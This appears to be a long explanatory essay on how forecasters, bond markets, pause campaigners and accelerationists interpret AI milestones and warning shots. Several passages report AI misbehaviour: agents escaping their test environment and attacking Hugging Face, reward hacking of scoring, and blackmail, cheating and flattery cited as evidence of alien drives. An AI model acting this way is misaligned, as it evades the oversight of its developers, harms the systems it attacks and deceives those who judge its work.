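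AI won gold at the last of the four olympiads. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that the systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and missing the sixth. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, and a prediction market on the bet paid out. Neither man seems to have published a fuller account of what he concluded, but Christiano had written beforehand that he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. By his definition, the hardest problem is normally the sixth, so he had committed himself to moving only part of the way to 40% and 50%.

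How the AI won also matters. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports OpenAI's claim that its model used only general-purpose techniques and wasn't built for the olympiad. If that is true, the medal was stronger evidence that powerful AI would come soon than a specialised theorem prover's medal would have been, because a general method is more likely to work elsewhere. It was probably weaker evidence for a hard takeoff. Christiano had expected a gold to suggest that progress depends on bursts of engineering effort rather than the steady growth of general models, but a general model won this one. A forecaster who commits to an update in advance can't foresee details like this, so she may have good reason to depart from it.

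The bet didn't cover catastrophe. Christiano's best-known estimates of its likelihood date from 2023, two years before the result, and Yudkowsky was already so pessimistic that a medal could hardly have raised his estimate.

### A panel changes its mind slightly

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked its current panel how important AI will be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and then between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Each member gave probabilities for the level AI would reach on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (of the century), agriculture is at level 9 (of the millennium), and the rise of humans is at level 10.

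In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expected level among experts who answered both times rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. It rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, and by only 0.07 among the public. A forecaster who moved a fifth of her probability up one level, for example from electricity to agriculture, would raise her expected level by 0.20. That is a modest change for a period that began around the time of the olympiad gold and included the release of several stronger models.

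The averages partly hide larger changes in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast.

The scale measures only the size of AI's impact, so a higher level isn't the same as a higher chance of catastrophe or of flourishing. A future in which AI cured nearly every disease and one in which it killed everybody could both be level 10. The panel answered before the Riemann proof and the attack on Hugging Face, so its revision couldn't have been a response to either.

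Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do, although those in the 2022 tournament were more sceptical than the experts. The median superforecaster expects that by 2028 an AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours, while the median expert expects this by 2030. But in a survey that began in May, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at only 0.88%.

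### From 3.38% to 17.42% in a year

Few people publish enough of their reasoning for others to see why their P(doom) changed, but the blogger Liam Robins did. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) assigned probabilities to eleven claims that would each undermine the case for doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that intelligence brings moral goodness. He combined these into what he calls his inside view, the estimate based on his own reasoning before deferring to anyone else, then cut it sharply to allow for other people's opinions. In 2026 he gave that article's results as 37.5% for the inside view and 3.38% overall, although the overall figure in its original title was 2.76%. He announced that his overall estimate had since risen to 17.42%.

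For the 2025 cut, Robins multiplied his estimate by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem worried either. A reader pointed out that because these factors multiply to 0.09, the answer could never exceed 9%, even if the inside view were 100%. Robins also applied the factors to the probability rather than the odds. Using the odds would have turned 37.5% into 5.1%.

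In 2026 he dropped the first and third factors and took a weighted average, with 40% of the weight on his own inside view, now 42.22%, and 60% on the superforecasters' 0.88%. Combining each year's inside view with each method shows where the rise came from:

| | Inside view of 2025 (37.5%) | Inside view of 2026 (42.22%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| New method | 15.5% | 17.4% |

The new method alone would have raised his estimate from 3.4% to 15.5%. His changed view of AI added about two more points, for a total rise of about 14 points. If we change the inside view first and the method second, the year's evidence accounts for even less, about 0.4 points.

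Much of the new method rests on arguments that he could have accepted in 2025. For instance, he now thinks it was naive to take comfort from officials' silence, but a government official had told him so in a comment the day after he posted the original. He also now argues that failed prophecies by cranks are weak evidence about warnings from leading scientists in their own field.

But his change in method was partly a response to a milestone. One of his reasons for trusting superforecasters less was that they had given the olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance, and that result came a month after his first article. He says he used to give them 80% of the weight. If he still did, his 2026 figure would be 9.1%, so the reduction to 60% added about eight points, four times as much as everything he had learned about AI itself. The tournament's results suggest that this reduction is too large, because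 the superforecasters' mistake was about mathematical ability, and accuracy on such questions had no clear connection with views on long-run risk.

In his inside view, he became more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040. He became less confident that intelligence leads to moral goodness, because AI systems had done things that they admitted were wrong. But companies and governments had begun to respond to these incidents, so his probability that people would notice a dangerous AI in time to stop it rose from 20% to 30%. Overall, his probability of avoiding doom by a wide margin fell from about 55% to 43%. Most of those 12 points went to futures in which humanity comes close to doom and pulls back, which rose from about 7% to 15%. Fewer than five points went to doom, so his P(doom) alone doesn't show most of the change.

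Another forecaster moved the other way, lowering their estimate from about 5% to 1% over a couple of years, and explained why in a post written in half an hour. At the time, expected dates for AGI seemed to be moving later, which would give governments longer to prepare. AI revenue was spreading across many companies, so no single one looked likely to become too powerful for the law to control. The public was also coming to dislike AI and might support limits on it. The post also listed reasons for more worry, such as rivalry between the United States and China, and a commenter asked how the full list justified the drop.

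The question is fair because that fall requires evidence about five times as likely in safe worlds as in doomed ones. Robins's overall estimate rose by about as much, a factor of six in the odds, but his inside view changed by a factor of only 1.2. The second forecaster called both figures a matter of "vibes" and didn't weight the considerations separately, so we can't tell how much of the change came from events. One of those considerations, lengthening timelines, has clearly weakened since. Progress in 2026 was fast enough that anyone reassured by it should now be somewhat less so.

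### What bond investors did

Investors also reveal something about their expectations when they lend money for ten or thirty years. Economic theory predicts that long-term interest rates should rise if people come to expect either doom or abundance from AI. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and may even want to borrow, while those who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for that date. If fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more interest.

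In a simple version of the theory, leaving out uncertainty about growth:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + 2 × expected growth + yearly chance of doom or bliss

Impatience is how much people prefer to have things now, and "bliss" means a world so abundant that money no longer matters. The 2 that multiplies growth is a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no chance of doom or bliss, the interest rate is 5%. It rises to 7% if people expect 3% growth, or if they expect 2% growth and a 2% chance of extinction each year, so an observer who saw only the interest rate couldn't tell which they expected.

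*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) tracks US government bond yields, the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The measurements run from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the fall lasted about six weeks.

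Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases according to whether Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the other 13. To check whether this was chance, they repeated the analysis thousands of times with random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, changes as extreme as those around the 17 releases would occur by chance less than 1% of the time over the shorter of their two windows and 4% over the longer. A second test, with different assumptions, gave a significant result only for the shorter window.

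Under the simple theory, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have needed a starting estimate of at least 2.9% a year, or about 26% over ten years, unless other news kept raising it. It's hard to believe that bond traders thought this in November 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also consider the model's assumptions implausible.

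Comparing two kinds of government bonds suggests that doom and bliss can't be the whole explanation. One kind protects the buyer against inflation and the other doesn't, but neither is worth anything to its owner after extinction. A change in the chance of extinction should therefore affect both prices in the same proportion. Around the releases, the ordinary long-term bonds gained value relative to the protected ones, though the result is only marginally significant. Investors may have been expecting lower inflation.

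People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same basic finding. In the first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi read the falls as a sign that investors expected less growth, saw less existential risk, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously, because AI releases move the price of bonds with no direct connection to it.

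By then other economists had proposed ways that good news about AI could lower yields. If AI's profits go mainly to rich households that save much of what they gain, those households will buy more bonds, which pushes yields down. Alternatively, the people who set bond prices may own few shares and fear for their wages, so they save more even though the economy is growing faster.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) offers a third explanation, that growth makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, so lenders can be more confident of being repaid. The paper estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced this in. If this explanation is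 right, the small falls in yields around model releases are a sign of optimism. But the cost of insuring against a US default should then have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found that it mostly followed its usual path.

None of these explanations fits easily with the results of *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), which compares 24 releases of closed models with 23 releases of open-weight models (ones anyone can download and modify). In its simplest comparison, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results hold when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models, but Björkegren's list of open models is broader. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought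 forecasts of AGI forward and those that pushed them back, the difference that mattered most in Andrews and Farboodi's study.

Forecasts of AGI moved similarly around open and closed releases. If investors were reacting to how soon powerful AI would arrive, yields should also have moved similarly around both. Investors may instead care about who will profit from AI, since anyone can build a business on an open model, while a closed one mainly enriches its owner. Open models may also lead more companies to borrow money for their own computers, which would raise interest rates even if nobody changed their estimate of the odds of catastrophe or flourishing.

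## Why do pause advocates want to act before the evidence is in?

Pause advocates want governments to act now, on the evidence that already exists, because they think people will still be arguing about what the latest AI achievement means when it is too late to respond. They would not be surprised that most members of the forecasting panel barely changed their view of AI in the year after the olympiad gold.

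### Smoke and fire alarms

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, no one reported it in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it 10% of the time.

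Yudkowsky (2017) concludes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people who suspect a fire are less afraid of being wrong about it than of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky argues that no AI milestone will have this effect. When a program does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people learn both that AI has improved and that the task was easier than they thought. The first impressive tasks AI completes will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that a computer can play superb chess without techniques that work on other problems. Yudkowsky thought the Go program AlphaGo owed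 more to general methods, but anyone could still say that Go had turned out to be easy. People who think mathematics is a special case can say much the same about the Riemann proof.

Yudkowsky doubts that experts would see AGI coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw one three years later. These examples show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often, because Yudkowsky chose inventions that arrived sooner than experts predicted.

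His test at a conference is more telling. Several famous researchers on a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered, both tentatively. Researchers who can't confidently name something AI won't be able to do in two years shouldn't be confident about its limits over ten.

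*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives AI winning olympiad gold as an example of a possible alarm, provided people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI won gold in 2025, but there was no such agreement, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

But one reader of his essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Developers and governments could similarly decide in advance what they will do when AI reaches a certain level. OpenAI's Critical threshold worked a little like this when the company restricted Astra in August 2026. So an alarm can work inside a single organisation that has agreed to obey it, as long as the organisation doesn't change the rule.

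### How developers make AI

Even a perfect alarm for AGI would show only that it was close, not that it would be deadly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would be, and that the danger comes from the way developers make AI. Developers grow a model's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line, and they can't look inside the result and explain why it does what it does.

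*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI development with spaceflight. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the craft, so they could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven crews they later sent to land on the Moon did so. When an AI does something nobody wanted, by contrast, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares liken these developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad and don't know that the poison is mercury.

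If this is right, a new milestone adds little to the case that superintelligence would be deadly, because the same kind of training produced the new model and the old one. It mainly shows that less time is left. Anthropic's failure to find a single root cause for its cybersecurity incidents fits the comparison with alchemists, but its success in correcting ten known failures fits less well, because the best corrections carried over to larger models.

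### Higher risk or less time?

PauseAI, an international campaign group, cites milestones mostly to show that time is short. PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, from around 2024, notes that the Metaculus forecast for a weak form of AGI had moved from 2057 to 2026 in about three years, and concludes, "We need to act on the small chance that we could be months away." By July 2026 the forecast had slipped to August 2028. The group also keeps a list, *State-of-the-art AI capabilities vs humans*, where an ability moves up as AI overtakes more people at it. In the September 2024 version, chess was in the top category, and planning and self-replication were in the bottom one.

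PauseAI sometimes makes a different claim, that a milestone makes AI more dangerous. It names two abilities that would bring "a new regime of increased risk": hacking better than the best hackers, and doing AI research as well as the best researchers. To support this claim, campaigners need evidence that catastrophe is more likely in worlds where AI reaches those levels, because evidence about the pace of progress can show only that time is short.

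A shortage of time can justify a pause even if P(doom) stays the same. Suppose a voter is sure that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. She thinks it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 10% if researchers first get a pause and use it well. She could support a pause now or wait two years for better evidence. Pausing now would delay the benefits of AI and might prove unnecessary. She considers these drawbacks as bad as adding two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. But if superintelligence arrives while she waits, it will be too late to pause.

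| | Chance that superintelligence arrives within two years | Risk if nobody ever pauses | Pause now (risk plus cost) | Wait two years, then pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the milestone | 5% | 20% | 10% + 2% = 12% | 10.5% |
| After the milestone | 40% | 20% | 10% + 2% = 12% | 14% |

The numbers are invented. Before the milestone, waiting is better because superintelligence will probably not arrive in the meantime. After it, pausing now is better, although she still puts the danger without a pause at 20%. She should change her mind once the chance that superintelligence arrives within two years passes 20%.

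The milestone would not change everyone's choice. Someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk from 2% to 1% would never accept a two-point loss in exchange, however close superintelligence was. Another person, who thinks a pause would cut the risk from 95% to 45%, should already have wanted one when the chance of superintelligence arriving was 5%. News about timing matters most to people in between, who think the danger is serious but had expected to have time to study it. They also have to believe a pause would lower the risk enough to justify the loss. If it lowered the risk only from 20% to 19%, our voter should always wait.

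### Would a smaller disaster wake people up?

Many people who worry about AI hope that a disaster will serve as a warning shot and persuade governments to act. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, criticizes this hope in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025). She thinks it is callous to hope for a disaster, and she doesn't expect one to persuade people who aren't ready for it.

In her example, an AI that runs hospital equipment decides that intensive-care patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest or settled on another explanation. Some start debating whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

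ChatGPT was Elmore's own warning shot. When she saw a computer hold a conversation, she became convinced that AI would surpass humans in her lifetime, and she left her job in another field to campaign. She says it affected her so strongly because she already had a detailed idea of what such an ability would mean. She wants campaigners to give the public that kind of understanding beforehand.

A reader replying to Elmore quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened its users. Some people saw a machine trying to intimidate humans, but many found it funny because it couldn't carry out its threats, and other AIs too weak to do much harm will often look ridiculous when they try.

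Yudkowsky and Soares add that a disaster may provoke the wrong response. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. They note that Covid-19 did not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory.

Other people expect more from warning shots. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old view, that the evidence would come only when it was too late, seems weaker now that AI has proved good at some things and bad at others. It adds that governments respond more easily to a failure they have seen than to a forecast. One of Elmore's readers cites political science research suggesting that policy often changes in bursts after a shock. Elmore replies that campaigners can use such moments only if they have prepared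 for them, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

They disagree more about what engineers could learn. Another reader compares AI accidents to plane crashes, which investigators study in detail to prevent the next one. This reader thinks researchers can't make AI safe during a pause because they need to see how it fails in real use. The book responds that aviation investigators can usually find out why a plane crashed, but AI developers can't yet find out why a model failed.

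### Why a warning can be bad news and still help

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of informative questions, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if a warning shot happened as if it didn't. This seems at first to contradict the hope that warning shots make people safer. Will Aldred, a reader, asked why the experts were so confident. He wrote that a warning shot suggests AI is dangerous but could also frighten leaders into reducing the danger, and that it wasn't obvious to him which effect was larger. The researchers replied that they had wondered about this too and hoped to study which kinds of AI behaviour would make policymakers respond.

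Both effects can occur at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard to control, it has a 50% chance of causing extinction, and if it is easy to control, the risk is zero. A warning shot has a 60% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 15% chance if it is easy, perhaps because of a careless mistake. Suppose also that people respond well to a warning shot, which cuts the 50% chance of extinction to 30%.

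If a warning shot happens, the chance that AI is hard to control rises from 20% to 50%, and the risk of extinction is 0.5 × 30% = 15%. If none happens, the chance that AI is hard to control falls to about 10.5%, and the risk of extinction is about 5.3%. Extinction is nearly three times as likely after a warning shot, even though the warning prevented extinction in many of the worlds where it happened.

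The experts' answers therefore don't show that warning shots make things worse, or that people would ignore them. To measure the effect of people's response, researchers would have to ask forecasters about two equally dangerous worlds, only one of which gets a warning. Aldred also noted that the most dangerous AI might be good at hiding its intentions. If so, a year without a warning shot is less reassuring than it is in this example.

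### What changed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning shot by most definitions. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an analysis from that summer which agrees with the book that superintelligence would kill everyone, gives criteria for judging whether such events will lead to action. They must come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly, surprise people, and clearly involve AI. They must also turn people against further AI development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready.

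The Hugging Face attack was sudden and plainly the work of AI, and it surprised even OpenAI. But it didn't disrupt most people's lives, and disruption seems to matter more than technical seriousness. The analysis compares two earlier cyberattacks that didn't depend on AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They damaged nothing physical, but the company shut its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

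Fortune's *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing major training runs for two weeks, strengthening the barriers around its test environments and recording more of its models' written reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

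eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes this as a slowdown of particular high-risk activities, not of all development. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and launched Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the attack. So a warning shot did slow a leading company, which counts against the bleakest view of them. But the delay lasted weeks, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was over.

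The September dispute over extinction began when Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Hubinger publicly backed him and gave his estimate of over 10%. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's statement, made weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, as either a blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators.

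Forecasters learned little about AI from these figures, because prominent researchers had been giving similar ones for years. But millions of people heard them in the same week and knew that others had too. In Yudkowsky's terms, that made the dispute more like a fire alarm than any test score or proof had been, though people still argued about whether the danger was real.

The attention has not yet produced a large movement. More than 300 people marched in London in February to demand a pause. Hundreds marched there in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 14 November, according to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*. PauseAI thinks turnout like this matters more than further evidence. In a post asking for funding, the group recalls a member of the European Parliament who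 agreed with its case but said they couldn't act without public support.

### Would a pause just move the work elsewhere?

A pause could increase the danger if only the more careful developers stop. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful company builds it first and a 30% chance if a careless one does. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 20%. If the careful company pauses and its chance of being first falls from 50% to 20%, the overall risk rises to 26%.

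Most pause advocates accept this, which is why many of them ask for a joint pause. SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026) describes a March campaign to get the head of each AI company to promise to pause if every other major developer did the same, so no company would have to pause alone. The organisers said that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already expressed openness to the idea. SFist objected that Chinese companies would have to join, which it said seemed impossible.

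The November protesters answered that the United States and China should sign a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published a draft treaty in May, modelled on the one that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. In July, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors proposed a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and let outsiders check their work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew governments might not listen but thought they should still recommend what would work.

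PauseAI proposes a treaty that would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so PauseAI says inspectors could enforce the treaty by tracking the chips, visiting data centres and monitoring electricity use. It admits that a badly designed pause could backfire.

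PauseAI also admits that a pause would get harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, people may eventually be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars. It therefore says governments should consider limiting the publication of new training methods and even limiting improvements to computer hardware. A pause that began with a few large companies could then restrict much of computer science. One of Elmore's critics thinks only a permanent totalitarian state could stop AI for good.

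The losses from a pause therefore depend heavily on how long it lasts. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports on a statement calling for a halt until there is broad public consent and scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe. If experts can always disagree about whether a new result shows that AI is dangerous, as Yudkowsky argues, they can probably also disagree about whether it shows that AI is safe, which would make scientific consensus hard to reach. PauseAI accepts that a pause could be permanent, saying that if nobody ever learns how to control such systems, nobody should ever train them.

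## Why do accelerationists read milestones as reassurance?

Some accelerationists think AI's progress has already proved the pessimists wrong. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, made this case in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. "Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted.

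According to Sacks, pessimists had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that the fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched.

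This is a better argument than saying that we are still alive, because it rests on a failed prediction. It should trouble anyone who expected a take-off by 2025. But someone who expects one only when AI can do most of the work of improving AI has much less reason to change her mind, since GPT-5 couldn't do that. Sacks allowed that things could change. By September 2026 he was telling OpenAI and Anthropic, "You guys are the frontier," according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. If two companies set the pace, the balance between rivals that had reassured him is weaker.

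The economist Tyler Cowen, who reprinted the post, thought GPT-5 was evidence against both utopian and destructive extreme scenarios. Accelerationists who cite steady progress as evidence against doom should accept that it also makes a sudden cure for ageing less likely.

Other critics who say pessimists have been wrong have different predictions in mind. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says pessimists' forecasts have failed "nearly without exception". Mock mainly complains that they didn't foresee how impulsively politicians would behave, and that mistake is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

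### How much can a safe record show?

Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, gives a more general reason to trust a safe record. He argues that new technologies nearly always bring risks, and that these usually show up quickly. Cars, railways and aeroplanes killed people as soon as they came into use. There are exceptions, such as refrigerators, which contained CFCs for more than forty years before chemists realised that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

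How much a safe record should reassure us depends on the level of ability at which AI would become dangerous. Suppose a forecaster considers three possibilities: AI isn't dangerous, it is dangerous at every level of ability, or it becomes dangerous only above a level it hasn't reached. If it is dangerous at every level, each milestone has an 80% chance of passing safely. The table shows how five safe milestones would change the probability she gives each possibility.

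| Possibility | Before | Chance of five safe milestones | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | 60% | 100% | 69% |
| Dangerous at every level | 20% | 33% | 8% |
| Dangerous only above a level not yet reached | 20% | 100% | 23% |

The safe milestones cut the odds that AI is dangerous at every level to about a third of what they were (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The hypothesis that danger begins later gains a little of the probability that the first hypothesis lost. Her overall probability that AI is dangerous falls from 40% to 31%. A thousand more safe milestones would lower it only to 25%, as long as AI stayed below the level where danger would begin.

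A safe record so far is evidence against only some pessimists' predictions. AI Frontiers argued that existing models already make a deliberate pandemic much more likely, so each year without one counts slightly against that claim. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, from "after", when it would succeed if it tried, so a safe record from "before" can't count against them. Carlsmith's view is in between. He expected a good number of warning shots before any catastrophe, so a long record with no serious incidents would have been evidence against his account.

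By late 2026 the record was less reassuring because of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose five milestones pass safely and the sixth brings such an incident, which had a 20% chance at each milestone if AI is dangerous at every level and a 5% chance otherwise. The five safe milestones would multiply the odds that AI is dangerous at every level by 0.42, and the incident would multiply them by four, leaving them 1.7 times as high as at the start. The incident has more effect than the five safe milestones combined because each safe milestone was likely whether or not AI is dangerous at every level.

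Hanania thinks such incidents look worse than they are. He compares the tests that produce them to crash tests of cars without seatbelts or airbags. The comparison fits AISI's tests, in which the developers' filters were off. But in July a model also got out of its test environment and into someone else's systems.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, says in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that the Hugging Face attack didn't surprise him much, because the agents were very persistent and had been told to hack. He thinks it is "a very, very big jump" from the attack to human extinction. He is right that it is much stronger evidence for more cyberattacks than for extinction.

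### Can anything count against the case for doom?

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked people who fear AI what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He thought they mostly had no answer except that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

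Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and would presumably lose their business if governments did what the book recommends. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour as evidence that AI has alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list better supports the idea that AI has human drives. They also object that the book dismisses good behaviour because companies train their models to seem friendly. You could just as easily suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone, but that isn't a plausible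 explanation without specific evidence.

Whether the drives are alien may matter less than either side suggests, since a person with selfish aims and vastly more power than everyone else would also be dangerous. It can be reasonable to learn more from blackmail than from politeness, just as a failed safety test can be more informative than a pass. But if seeing blackmail raises someone's probability of alien drives, then looking for it and not finding it must lower that probability at least a little, by conservation of expected evidence.

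The two sides also disagree about whether evolution is a good guide to AI training. Soares argues that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans use birth control. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns during life. Training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly, which makes it more like an upbringing. Upbringing often does pass on values. For example, someone raised where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. This argument weakens the comparison with evolution, but upbringing sometimes fails too, and a child who turns out badly usually can't overpower humanity, as an AI might.

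It isn't true that pessimists have predicted nothing. Several of their expectations have been at least partly tested:

| What pessimists expected | What has happened |
|---|---|
| AI that is good at long tasks will get past obstacles, including ones people put there | OpenAI's agents got past the limits of their test in July 2026 |
| AI had over a 16% chance of olympiad gold by 2025, twice what Christiano thought | AI won gold in 2025 |
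| No achievement will make people agree that AGI is close | They didn't agree after the olympiad gold |
| AI may follow instructions to a literal extreme | Language models usually do what the user meant |
| One project will pull far ahead of the rest (in Sacks's account) | This hadn't happened by August 2025 |

The successes in this table are good evidence against people who thought AI would stay a passive tool, but weaker evidence against Barnett and colleagues, who also expect capable AI. Eight months before the Hugging Face attack, they named reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring, as one of the most plausible future risks. METR's finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked fits that description quite well.

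If two theories predict the same things until superintelligence arrives, no earlier milestone can show which is right. Defenders of the pessimists point out that this makes the optimists' theory as hard to refute as the pessimists'. But the theories differ in some of what they predict before then. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, as is true of Microsoft today. They think people will use this period to find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the fixes to hold. They compare AI to captive dragons that will kill their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow.

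A long series of fixes that keep working on stronger models would be evidence against catastrophe, especially if they work when a model has the chance to misbehave unobserved. Anthropic's fixes for ten known failures, which worked on larger models, are a small step toward such a series. Developers learning to identify a model's aims well enough to predict what it will do in new situations would also be evidence against catastrophe.

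Pessimists have been vaguest about where to draw the line between "before" and "after". An AI crosses it when it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, but nobody can tell from a test score when that will be. A vague theory can become less credible even if nothing ever refutes it. Suppose an optimist gives a 90% chance that the next generation of models will accept correction, while a pessimist's theory gives each result a 50% chance. If the models do accept correction, the odds shift towards the optimist by a factor of 1.8.

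### Would forecasts of abundance pass the same test?

Optimists would find Andreessen's questions just as hard to answer. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) discusses the claim in Andreessen's essay that AI can "make everything we care about better". That claim has no date or measurement attached, so no disappointing year could refute it.

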